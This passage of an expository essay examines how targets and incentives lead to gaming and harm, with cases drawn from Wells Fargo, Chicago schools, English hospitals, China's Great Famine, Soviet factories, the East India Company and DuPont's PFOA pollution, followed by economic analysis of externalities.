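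Those settlements cost the bank $185 million. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $100 million went to the bureau, $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator, and $50 million to Los Angeles. The bank abolished its product sales goals the following month, and the board cancelled or took back more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay. In February 2020 the bank paid another $3 billion. According to Paul, Weiss' *Wells Fargo Reaches Resolutions with DOJ and SEC for $3 Billion*, $500 million of this was for harmed investors, and the settlement included a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend criminal charges while a company keeps to agreed terms.

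The most unusual penalty came in 2018, when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its controls. The Fed lifted the cap after seven years (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* puts the scandal's penalties and compensation at over $5 billion in total. One public enforcement action was still open when the order ended, a 2024 agreement on the bank's money-laundering controls. Three former executives had settled their own cases for $150,000 in total, though the regulator had first sought $18.5 million.

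### Altered test answers in Chicago

The Wells Fargo case is known because of a scandal, so it can't show how often targets lead to cheating. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) came closer to measuring this, because they had test answers from elementary schools across Chicago between 1993 and 2000. In 1996 the city began to put low-scoring schools on probation and to make some low-scoring pupils repeat a year. A teacher alone with the answer sheets could help both the school and its pupils by changing wrong answers.

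Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating by teachers. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and sank the next, since pupils who had learned the material should have kept most of their gain. The second was unusual answer patterns, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A teacher in a hurry is likely to fill in the same block of answers on one sheet after another.

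A gifted teacher may produce a jump in scores, and pupils who have practised the same topic may answer alike, but these innocent causes have little reason to occur together. Suppose one list contains the 50 classes out of 1,000 with the most suspicious scores, and another the 50 with the most suspicious answers. If the two signs were unrelated, we would expect about two or three classes to be on both lists. If 40 are on both, cheating probably explains most of the overlap.

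Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year. The true rate could be higher, because a teacher who changed a few scattered answers would produce neither a large gain in scores nor an unusual pattern of answers. Cheating also became more common in low-scoring classes after the 1996 reforms. In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting about 120 classes under supervision. Scores in the suspected classes fell sharply, while classes with large gains but normal answer patterns kept most of theirs.

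The reforms also changed what honest teachers did. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob 2005) found that Chicago's reading and maths scores rose steeply after 1996 compared with those in other Midwestern cities. Younger pupils did no better on a separate state exam that carried no penalties, which suggests that much of their gain was specific to the high-stakes test. Teachers also shifted effort from science and social studies to the rewarded subjects, as the two-task model predicts.

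### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000 the British government adopted strict waiting-time targets for hospitals in England, and soon began rating each hospital from zero to three stars. The chief executive of a hospital with no stars could lose their job. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) assessed this system, nicknamed "targets and terror", in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. Reported waits fell sharply. The share of emergency patients who spent over four hours in the department dropped from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent by mid-2004.

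Bevan and Hood also described hospitals gaming the targets. Some brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside, because the four-hour wait was timed only from when they came in. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood could not tell how common such gaming was, because nobody had systematically audited the figures.

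Hospitals might have improved without the targets, or improved only on paper. Scotland provides a natural experiment because it had a very similar health service but did not adopt the English system. Carol Propper and colleagues (2008), in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared how waits changed in the two countries over the same years. The share of people on the list who had waited more than six, nine or twelve months fell in England relative to Scotland. They found this reduction in both published and unpublished data, though its size differed.

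*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by Propper and her colleagues, found no sign that English hospitals had cut back on care that the government monitored less closely, or that patients were leaving hospital in worse health. This doesn't contradict the evidence from Bristol, since harm to a few dozen patients would hardly alter a national average.

The four-hour emergency target may even have saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that unusually many patients left the department just before the limit, so doctors were clearly responding to it. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards. Even so, the economists estimated that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 per cent.

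### Why some targets work

Strong incentives alone don't explain why some targets led to much more gaming than others. English hospital managers and Wells Fargo's branch staff both feared for their jobs. The cases suggest other explanations, but there are too few of them to be sure.

Targets differ in how close the proxy measure is to the real goal. People on a waiting list mostly want to be treated sooner, so a hospital that honestly shortens the wait has done them some good. A bank account, by contrast, has little value unless the customer uses it. Even an honest Wells Fargo banker could meet the sales target by persuading people to accept accounts they did not need.

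It also matters who would notice a false figure. A patient knows roughly how long she has waited, but most Wells Fargo customers did not know about the extra accounts, and Chicago pupils did not see their answer sheets again. The opportunity to cheat is greatest when the people being judged also produce the figures, as with the inflated harvest reports of Maoist China, or control what the inspector sees, as with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. English hospitals also reported their own waiting times, and Bevan and Hood recommended better auditing and less predictable measurement.

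People also need an honest way to meet the target. A Wells Fargo banker who had run out of willing customers could only miss the goal or cheat. English hospitals, by contrast, could pay for more operations because the government increased health spending sharply after 2000. Scotland's health budget grew too, so money alone can't explain England's greater progress, but without the extra money the English targets might have led to more gaming.

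An organisation can keep some measures out of its pay rules and use them to check the others. Jacob could tell that some of Chicago's gains were specific to the test that carried penalties because the state exam carried none. In 2002, Wells Fargo began tracking the share of accounts that customers funded, as a check on the quality of sales. It later based managers' and bankers' bonuses partly on that share, which gave them a reason to fake it too.

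## Failures in states: China's grain reports and the East India Company

Wells Fargo's managers could hide the truth from their own board, but not from a newspaper, the city of Los Angeles or federal regulators. Its customers could also move to another bank. A government that controls the press and the courts faces far fewer of these checks. It has no outside regulator, the people it harms may be unable to leave, and its leaders may know only what their subordinates tell them.

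China in the late 1950s was an extreme case. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how the government had merged private farms into collectives, banned private grain markets and private stores of grain, and stopped peasants from moving away. Villagers ate in communal kitchens from whatever grain the state left them. Estimates of deaths in the 1959-1961 famine range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

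### From record harvests to famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. He had already humiliated senior colleagues who urged caution, and he promoted enthusiasts. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces what local officials then told him about the harvest.

In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. Other places quickly outdid it, and by September Guangdong was claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. Chinese rice farmers today average about 7 tonnes. All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' data overstated their 1958 output, from 13 per cent in Jilin to 308 per cent in Shandong. China's leaders knew that officials exaggerated, but badly underestimated by how much. The harvest was really about 200 million tonnes, yet in November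 the vice-premier for agriculture told Mao that, after allowing for inflated reports, it was about 425 million and certainly no less than 375 million.

The government acted on these figures. Mao worried about what to do with the surplus and proposed sowing less grain, and the area under grain fell by about 10 per cent in 1959. Some 41 million people had already left farm work for industry and other jobs. The 1959 harvest was 15 per cent smaller than the 1958 harvest, but procurement, the grain the state took from the countryside, rose by at least 10 per cent. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. That grain could have fed about 22 million people for a year, based on the amount Meng and colleagues consider enough for heavy labour.

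At a party meeting in July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign and the false reports. Mao purged him, and local officials went on reporting high yields. In Xinyang, a district of Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. Mao did not learn of this until October 1960, according to Fan and colleagues. He then sent his own security guards to their home villages to find out what was happening, apparently because he no longer trusted his colleagues to tell him.

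Some relief measures began in the summer of 1960, but the government did not send large amounts of grain to the countryside until 1961, when it also raised grain imports from 66,000 tonnes to 5.8 million. By Fan and colleagues' low-end estimates, deaths fell from 10.1 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1961. Yet villages kept less grain on average in 1961 than in any of the previous three years, and state granaries had held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960, so earlier relief could probably have saved millions of people.

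### Fixed quotas or false reports

After procurement, the 1959 harvest left the rural population with about 2,300 calories per person per day, and Meng and colleagues estimate that 804 would have prevented mass deaths. So grain must have been very unevenly distributed. Surprisingly, death rates rose most in the provinces that grew the most food per person.

False statistics could have produced that pattern, so Meng and colleagues estimated harvests from weather, land and population rather than from official reports. They also compared 511 counties, using the 1990 census to count survivors from each birth year. Counties with better growing conditions had lost more of the children born around the famine.

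Their explanation is that the government fixed each region's quota in advance, using harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from fertile regions. Their example has two farming regions and a city, each needing 100 tonnes of grain. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets quotas that give all three the same amount on average.

| Tonnes of grain | Fertile region | Poorer region | City |
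|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year the fertile region goes hungry, even though it grew the most. The two farming regions together still have 201 tonnes, which is just enough to feed both.

Meng and colleagues estimated how many deaths this caused by measuring how death rates rose with the gap between each province's expected and actual harvest. They calculated that 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths would not have happened without that gap. The estimate is rough and can't distinguish the harm of taking too much grain from the harm of sending relief too late.

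Before the Great Leap, local leaders often under-reported harvests so that their villages could keep more grain. Fixed quotas were meant to remove this incentive. If the quota does not depend on this year's report, nobody gains by lying about the harvest, but an honest report of a bad harvest does not reduce the quota either.

Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was so rigid. When floods struck Hubei province in 1954, the government cut its procurement there from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in grain from elsewhere. In their data, provinces with worse harvests generally gave up less grain in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. They conclude that quotas failed to adjust in those two years because the central government did not know how bad the harvests were.

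They tested this by comparing two decisions. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the rest to return to the villages. In 1959 provincial officials were already returning more grain where the famine was worse, but the central government did not take less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Provincial officials apparently knew about the famine before the central government did.

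However, the leadership may have known about the famine and still failed to act. The historian Frank Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) that it had evidence of mass starvation and pressed on. Fan and colleagues mention that a few officials reported shortages in 1959. The central government told them to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials reported that they had, although the famine had grown worse. Accurate figures may also have existed. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to publish whatever pleased their local leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

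The two explanations are compatible. Quotas based on past harvests would have taken too much in 1959 even if every official had been honest, and inflated reports raised the quotas and delayed relief.

### Promotions and grain

Officials' career prospects may explain why some provinces took more grain than others. The Communist Party's Central Committee had full members and lower-ranking alternate members. The Politburo ranked above both and had about 20 members, most of them veterans of the revolution. It was very hard for anyone without a revolutionary record to enter it (Farley 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*). Full members therefore had little left to gain by impressing Mao, while alternates could still hope to become full members.

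Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, reported that provinces run by alternate members had about 3 per cent higher excess procurement than those run by full members, and about 1 more death per thousand people. They estimated that political rank explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

This figure is now doubtful because the journal later attached an expression of concern to *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* over errors in the paper, and the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again by comparing officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, and found an especially large difference in procurement at that line. Another reason for caution is that Meng and colleagues found that a province's productivity predicted its famine deaths far better than several measures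 of its political zeal did, including the scale of the 1957 purges, which Kung and Chen had used.

### Hiding capacity in Soviet factories

Chinese officials benefited from exaggerating harvests because they got the credit for a record while peasants lost the grain. Soviet factory managers had the opposite incentive, because planners raised targets after a good year and the managers had to meet the new targets themselves. Economists call this practice of raising targets the ratchet principle. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the manager's choice between a higher bonus now and a harder target later.

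Suppose a plant can build 120 tractors a year and its target is 100. The manager earns 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and 20 roubles for each extra tractor. Planners raise the next year's target to whatever he builds and never lower it. He expects to stay for five years, and he expects late steel deliveries to limit him to 105 tractors in one of the last four.

- If he builds 120 in the first year, he earns 1,400 roubles. His target is now 120, so he earns 1,000 in each of the three normal years that follow and nothing in the year of the late steel. The total is 4,400 roubles.
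- If he builds 105 every year, he earns 1,100 roubles in the first year and 1,000 in each of the other four. The total is 5,100.

He is better off hiding his spare capacity, and the country loses 60 tractors over the five years. He can safely run the plant at full capacity only in his last year, when his successor will inherit the target.

The ratchet weakens a bonus even if the manager never risks missing a target. In a simple version of Weitzman's model, planners move the target a fraction *λ* of the way to actual output each year, and the manager discounts future income at a yearly rate *r*. A bonus of *b* per tractor is then worth *b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*) to him. If *r* is 10 per cent and *λ* is one half, a bonus of 20 roubles is worth about 3.

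In the 1950s, the economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet émigrés, and former managers among them described hiding capacity. Such interviews can't show how much output the country lost. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues dispute the conventional view that a ratchet, which raises targets after good results, leads managers to produce below their potential. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good results, but that managers then saw them as easier to meet. A rising target therefore gives managers a reason to hold back only if it rises faster than their ability to meet it.

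### A company that became a government

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a trading firm with a royal monopoly. By 1765 it had an army, had defeated the rulers of Bengal, and had gained the right to collect taxes there from more people than lived in Britain.

The directors in London had little control over their employees in Asia. A letter and its reply could take more than a year, and because salaries were low, many employees traded on their own account. A captain could spend months carrying his own goods between Asian ports and blame the weather for the delay.

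Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, mapped 4,572 of the Company's voyages between 1601 and 1833. They found that captains pursuing private business had linked scattered ports into a dense trading network. Erikson told Scientific American, in *Rogue Captains Built First Global Market*, that the network gave the Company access to more goods and helped it respond better to changes in Asian markets. So the captains' disobedience may have cost shareholders less than the directors feared, or even benefited them. The voyage records can't show how much the Company would have earned if the captains had obeyed.

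In Bengal, private trade did more harm because the Company's employees could call on soldiers. Weavers there often could not refuse a bad price, as a merchant in an independent port could. Employees also claimed exemption from the inland tolls that local merchants had to pay. Bengal's ruler, Mir Qasim, removed this advantage by abolishing the tolls for everyone, and the dispute led to war. Some employees made enormous fortunes. Robert Clive, who led the Company's conquest of Bengal, received £234,000 from the ruler he helped to install in 1757.

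Then the rains failed, and famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, estimated that at least a third of the population had died. That would be about 10 million people, though some modern historians put the toll far lower. Hastings reported to the directors that the Company had nevertheless collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. It had kept collections at their old level by force, partly through a levy that made surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. As in China, the authorities kept demanding a normal year's revenue despite poor harvests.

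The Company was also failing its shareholders. They had voted themselves higher dividends because they expected riches from Bengal, but the army was expensive and unsold tea was piling up in London. After a banking crisis in June 1772, the Company could not pay its debts and asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and limited dividends until it repaid the loan.

Parliament also passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta, barred senior officials from private trade, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about government and revenue. Hastings became the first governor-general, but his council could outvote him and regularly did so for two years. In 1784 Parliament set up a Board of Control in London to supervise the Company's political, military and tax decisions, leaving trade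 to the directors. Hastings's successor, Lord Cornwallis, later raised salaries and enforced a ban on private trade by tax collectors. These reforms gave the Company an outside regulator that answered to British voters, and Bengalis had no say in choosing it.

### Whether a free press and elections prevent famine

The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the early 1980s that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Newspapers alert the government to hunger early, and elections give it a reason to act. India had repeated famines under British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed two to three million people, but has had none on that scale since independence. Mao himself told party officials in 1962 that without democracy they could not know what was happening below them.

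Ireland is an awkward case for the argument about the press. About a million people died in the famine that began there in 1845, although Ireland sent members to the British Parliament and newspapers reported the deaths in detail. The information reached London in time, but most of the hungry could not vote, so they had no power to punish the government for ignoring it. Sen can therefore reasonably say that this was not a democracy.

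Critics also point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died in food crises under elected governments. Niger's president denied there was a famine. Sen's defenders can reply that these crises killed far fewer people than the famines in China and Bengal, or that these democracies did not function properly. But if any democracy that suffers a famine counts as not functioning, no evidence could contradict Sen's claim.

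Democracies are also richer on average, and wealth alone makes famine less likely. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess reduced this problem by comparing states within India from 1958 to 1992. They found that state governments distributed more food after bad harvests and spent more on relief after floods where newspaper circulation was higher. States with higher circulation may differ in other ways, but this finding supports Sen's explanation more directly than a count of famines does.

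A free press and competitive national elections may help to prevent famine, but they are evidently not the only way. China still has neither, and it has had no famine since 1961. Its government cut procurement from almost 30 per cent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965, which left villages with more grain if the planners misjudged a harvest.

Sen never claimed that democracy prevents everyday malnutrition, which is less visible and less newsworthy than famine. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze estimated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years than the whole Chinese famine caused.

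## Costs that fall on outsiders

Wells Fargo's sales targets eventually cost its shareholders billions, and the East India Company's conquests nearly bankrupted it. But a firm can also harm outsiders while serving its owners perfectly, because its accounts leave out costs that other people bear. Even honest, well-informed managers will ignore those costs if they base their decisions on the accounts.

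Suppose a dye factory dumps 100 tonnes of waste a year into a river, and each tonne kills £50 worth of fish at a trout farm downstream. The factory could treat the waste instead, at a cost of £1 for the first tonne, £2 for the second, and so on up to £100 for the last. The factory earns nothing by treating waste, so it treats none, and the farm loses £5,000 a year.

Treating all the waste would cost £5,050, slightly more than the fish are worth. The best outcome is to treat only the 50 tonnes that cost £50 or less each to treat. That costs £1,275 and saves £2,500 worth of fish, a net gain of £1,225.

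### A tax or a bargain

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that the state could close this kind of gap with a tax equal to the harm. If the works has to pay £50 for each tonne it dumps, it will treat the 50 cheap tonnes and pay the tax on the rest. The government doesn't need to know what treatment costs, because the works will compare that cost with the tax. But it does need to know how much harm an extra tonne does, measure how much the works dumps, and resist its lobbying for a lower rate.

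Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the works and the farm might reach the same result by themselves. If the farm has a legal right to clean water, the works will treat the 50 tonnes that are cheap to treat and pay the farm to accept the rest. If the works has a right to dump, the farm will pay it to treat those 50 tonnes. The river ends up equally clean in both cases, although the law determines who pays.

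This requires both sides to know about the harm and its source. The law has to be clear about who holds the right, and the bargaining has to cost less than the £1,225 there is to gain. One works and one farm might manage it. If the waste harmed 5,000 households instead, each would have a reason to let the others pay, and somebody would have to organise them. Coase knew that bargaining is often too expensive, and he wanted economists to compare flawed markets with flawed governments case by case.

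Courts and regulators can also make a polluter pay after the harm is done. This gives the polluter the same incentive as Pigou's tax only if the expected sanction equals the harm.

### DuPont's choice in 1984

The chemical company DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. From 1951 its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew.

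By the end of the 1970s, DuPont's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, did not break down and built up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the offspring of rats exposed to PFOA. DuPont then monitored seven babies whose mothers had worked with PFOA during pregnancy, and two had defects of the eyes or nostrils. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 it sent employees to quietly collect tap water from the surrounding area, and the samples contained PFOA.

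That May, the heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but install an incinerator to destroy the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted to stop using it. They carried on as before, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Stopping the use of PFOA would have put at risk profits of $100 million to $200 million a year, with a total present value of about $1.1 billion in 1984. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the total cost of building it and running it forever at $18.8 million in 1984 money. The total would have been nearer $15 million if DuPont had shut it down in 2013, when the company stopped using PFOA.

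"Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case" puts the health costs of DuPont's PFOA pollution at no less than $369 million. This covers six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA, among the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts. It includes 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year. The estimate values each life lost at $3.6 million in 1984 money and leaves out environmental damage, people who lived further away and the suffering of survivors. The paper calls the estimate ultraconservative, which is debatable, because it applies a doubled risk of kidney cancer to all 70,000 people although some had been much less exposed than others. But even a tenth of $369 million would be about twice the cost of an incinerator to destroy the PFOA.

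### When polluting pays

DuPont would bear these health costs only if someone caught it and made it pay. If the incinerator costs *A* and would remove the whole liability, it is worth buying when *A* is less than the expected sanction, which for a penalty *F* after *t* years is *p* × *F* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. The break-even probability of being caught is therefore:

*p*\* = *A* × (1 + *r*)^*t* / *F*

In 2005 DuPont committed about $474 million, mostly to settle a class action over drinking water and to fund a health study and medical monitoring. In 2017 it paid $671 million to settle some 3,500 individual lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales discounted these sums to 1984 at 9.8 per cent, the return on short-term government bills that year. This made the 2005 money worth about $66 million and the 2017 money about $31 million, a total they rounded to $100 million. Dividing the incinerator's $18.8 million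 cost by $100 million gives a break-even probability of about 19 per cent. If the probability of having to pay was lower than that, polluting was cheaper for shareholders than buying the incinerator.

The break-even probability falls quickly if the same payments arrive sooner:

| When DuPont pays | Value in 1984 | Expected sanction at a 5% chance | At 10% | At 20% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
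| As it happened | $100m | $5m | $10m | $20m | 19% |
| Ten years earlier | $255m | $13m | $26m | $51m | 7.4% |
| Twenty years earlier | $649m | $32m | $65m | $130m | 2.9% |

Some of Shapira and Zingales's arithmetic is wrong. They say that if the payments had come twenty years earlier, their 1984 value would have been $746 million and the break-even probability 2.5 per cent, but these figures do not fit their own discount rate of 9.8 per cent. They also say that $1 billion paid in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. At that rate it was worth only $46 million, and the break-even probability would be 41 per cent. The actual payments were worth $100 million in 1984 only because DuPont paid so much of the money in 2005.

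They discounted the profits from Teflon at 17.1 per cent, which they describe as 9.8 per cent plus a risk premium of 8 per cent, but those add up to 17.8 per cent. Correcting this lowers the value of the profits by about 5 per cent, to a figure that still rounds to $1.1 billion, and does not affect the 19 per cent threshold. The choice of 9.8 per cent matters more, because a three-month rate is an odd guide to payments decades away. Their appendix mentions a ten-year rate of 13.5 per cent on the day of the meeting. Using that rate for both the incinerator and the sanctions raises the threshold to about 27 per cent, which makes polluting look even more profitable.

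The bill has also grown since 2017. In 2023 DuPont and two companies that came out of it, Chemours and Corteva, agreed to pay $1.185 billion to American water suppliers over PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. Much of that contamination was unrelated to Parkersburg. Even counting the full settlement adds only about $31 million to the 1984 value of the sanctions and lowers the threshold to about 15 per cent.

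### Why nothing stopped it

Litigation came too late because the victims did not know they had grounds to sue, and few people outside the industry had heard of PFOA. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study its effects further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Copies of a 1994 internal memo about PFOA were numbered, and recipients had to return them for shredding. The secret came out only after the Tennants, a farming family, lost their cattle, which had drunk from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, found a passing mention of PFOA among tens of thousands of company documents.

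Regulators depended on DuPont for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies go on using existing chemicals unless the Environmental Protection Agency had evidence of a substantial risk. Often only the manufacturer had that evidence, and it had to report the evidence only if it considered the risk substantial. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports harder to connect. Its own safety limit for drinking water was 1 part per billion. After it found higher levels near the plant, a team that DuPont and the state regulator had jointly appointed raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. Former regulators also went to work for DuPont or its consultants.

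The people in charge did not worry about their reputations either, because most of them were gone before the public found out. By 2003, when the press first took a serious interest, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no press coverage that linked the other ten to the pollution. Locally, the plaintiffs' reputations suffered more than DuPont's, because the company was the biggest employer in town. People walked out of restaurants when the Tennants came in.

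Coase's solution of private bargaining could not have worked here, because the residents did not know that they had anything to bargain about. Both sides could have gained from a bargain, since the incinerator would have cost less than $270 for each of the 70,000 residents and the harm averaged more than $5,000 each. A tax on PFOA would also have failed, because the government did not know how much harm the chemical was doing.

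### What the executives were thinking

Polluting would have paid for DuPont if the chance of being caught was below 19 per cent, but that threshold doesn't tell us what chance its executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think the executives' estimate was well below 19 per cent, because the company was caught only through a series of unlikely events. Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies, took the Tennants' case through a family connection. DuPont's lawyers had written candid emails without realising that a court could make the company hand them over. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team then used settlement money to pay residents for blood tests, which made a huge health study possible. If these four events were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four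 happening would be about 6 per cent.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any chain of events seems unlikely if we describe it in enough detail, and DuPont might have been caught another way. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency offered companies lighter penalties for reporting chemical risks late. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Evidently many companies had withheld information about risks without being caught.

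It is also uncertain whether the executives made any such calculation. The official who wrote up the 1984 meeting noted a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. When Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pollute* covered an earlier version of the research, a DuPont spokesman said that the company had acted in the good-faith belief that low levels were safe, and that the juries had not heard scientific evidence on whether PFOA causes the diseases. Zingales called the statement highly misleading, because both sides had agreed to accept the science panel's conclusions.

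Shapira and Zingales also note that DuPont's staff called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", which suggests that the staff expected a large penalty. However, the two researchers date the phrase to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another, so it is poor evidence of what anyone expected in 1984. If the executives expected a smaller penalty, polluting would have looked even more attractive to them. In its 2017 version, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* said that the documents suggest "a rational decision". The documents fit that reading, but they also fit a less deliberate one, in which managers with the same incentives and a profitable product avoided finding out how dangerous it was.

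DuPont is a single company that got caught, so we can't tell from it how common such cases are. Shapira and Zingales chose it partly because a rich and respected company with a long-term outlook seemed an unlikely offender. The case is therefore good evidence that a strong reputation does not prevent this kind of harm.

### Adding up the damage

Economists can estimate the total harm from some kinds of pollution even if no scandal has exposed it. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) did this for air pollution in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, using a computer model of how pollution spreads and affects people, crops and buildings. They added one ton of a pollutant at one source, recalculated the damage across the country, and repeated this for each of six pollutants at about 10,000 sources. The increase in damage is the harm done by one more ton at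 that source, which a government would need to know to set Pigou's tax. Multiplying it by actual emissions gives the damage from each source.

The total for 2002 was $184 billion, not counting climate change. Most of it came from early deaths. They compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is what its output sells for minus the cost of the materials and services it buys in. Value added has to cover all the industry's wages and profits. In seven industries, the damage was clearly larger:

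| Industry | Damage in 2002 | Damage per $1 of value added |
|---|---|---|
| Waste incineration | $4.9bn | $6.72 |
| Oil-fired power | $1.8bn | $5.13 |
| Sewage treatment | $2.1bn | $4.69 |
| Coal-fired power | $53.4bn | $2.20 |
| Stone quarrying | $0.5bn | $1.89 |
| Marinas | $2.2bn | $1.51 |
| Other petroleum and coal products | $0.7bn | $1.35 |

The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* explains that the results mean these industries pollute too much, not that they should close. Sewage works, for example, are on the list partly because their fees understate their value to a city. If the industries had to pay for the damage, they would pollute less, charge more and probably produce less.

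Coal-fired power was the largest source, causing more than a quarter of all the damage. Much of this damage was legal. The government capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and let them trade permits to emit it, but Muller and colleagues found that an extra ton from most plants did more harm, in dollars, than a permit cost. They estimated that the right cap would reduce the damage by about $30 billion a year while raising the plants' clean-up costs only slightly. An owner who obeyed the law and maximised profit would still have emitted too much, because permits were too cheap.

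These figures depend heavily on how many deaths the model attributes to fine particles and the value it puts on a life. Under different assumptions about health and climate change, the damage from coal ranges from 0.8 to 5.6 times the industry's value added. The trend over time may be more reliable than the level. *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* estimates that air-pollution damage fell from roughly 30 per cent of output after the Second World War to under 10 per cent in 2016. The $184 billion estimated for 2002 was only about 2 per cent of output, so such estimates can differ widely. After the Clean Air Act passed in 1970, output minus pollution damage grew faster than output itself, so regulation can evidently narrow the gap between firms' interests and the public's.

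Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2023) made a similar estimate for greenhouse gases in *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages*. It covered roughly 15,000 listed companies worldwide, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. Climate damage from a company's emissions averaged about 44 per cent of its operating profit. The median was only 3.6 per cent, as the University of Mannheim (2023) reports; the average is much higher because of a small number of very heavy emitters. If companies had to pay for this damage, a typical one would lose little of its profit, but some of the heaviest emitters might go out of business.

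Greenstone and his co-authors do not blame the companies alone, since customers buy what they make. The economist Paul Romer gave the Associated Press (2023) an example from his move from New York to Boston. The removal firm's emissions counted as corporate damage, but the emissions from driving some of his books there himself did not. If the figures put the firm out of business, he would drive everything himself and total emissions would be no lower. But customer demand can't explain all of the damage. *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages*, by Greenstone and his co-authors, reports large differences between companies in the same industry, which suggests that some could cut their emissions and stay in business.

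### Benefits that firms do not keep

Outsiders also gain from companies in ways that never appear in the companies' profits. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving as profit until competitors copy the idea and prices fall. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by William Nordhaus, who also worked on the air-pollution estimates, covers how much of the growth in American productivity between 1948 and 2001 went to profits and how much to lower prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations, or $1 for about every $44 that other people gained.

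Most of that gain went to customers. Someone who buys from the innovator is part of the transaction, so a lower price is not strictly an externality. But people who buy a copy from a rival firm benefit from an innovator they have never paid. The estimate is an average over the whole non-farm business sector. It may understate the innovators' share, because some productivity growth came from public research and better education, not from companies.

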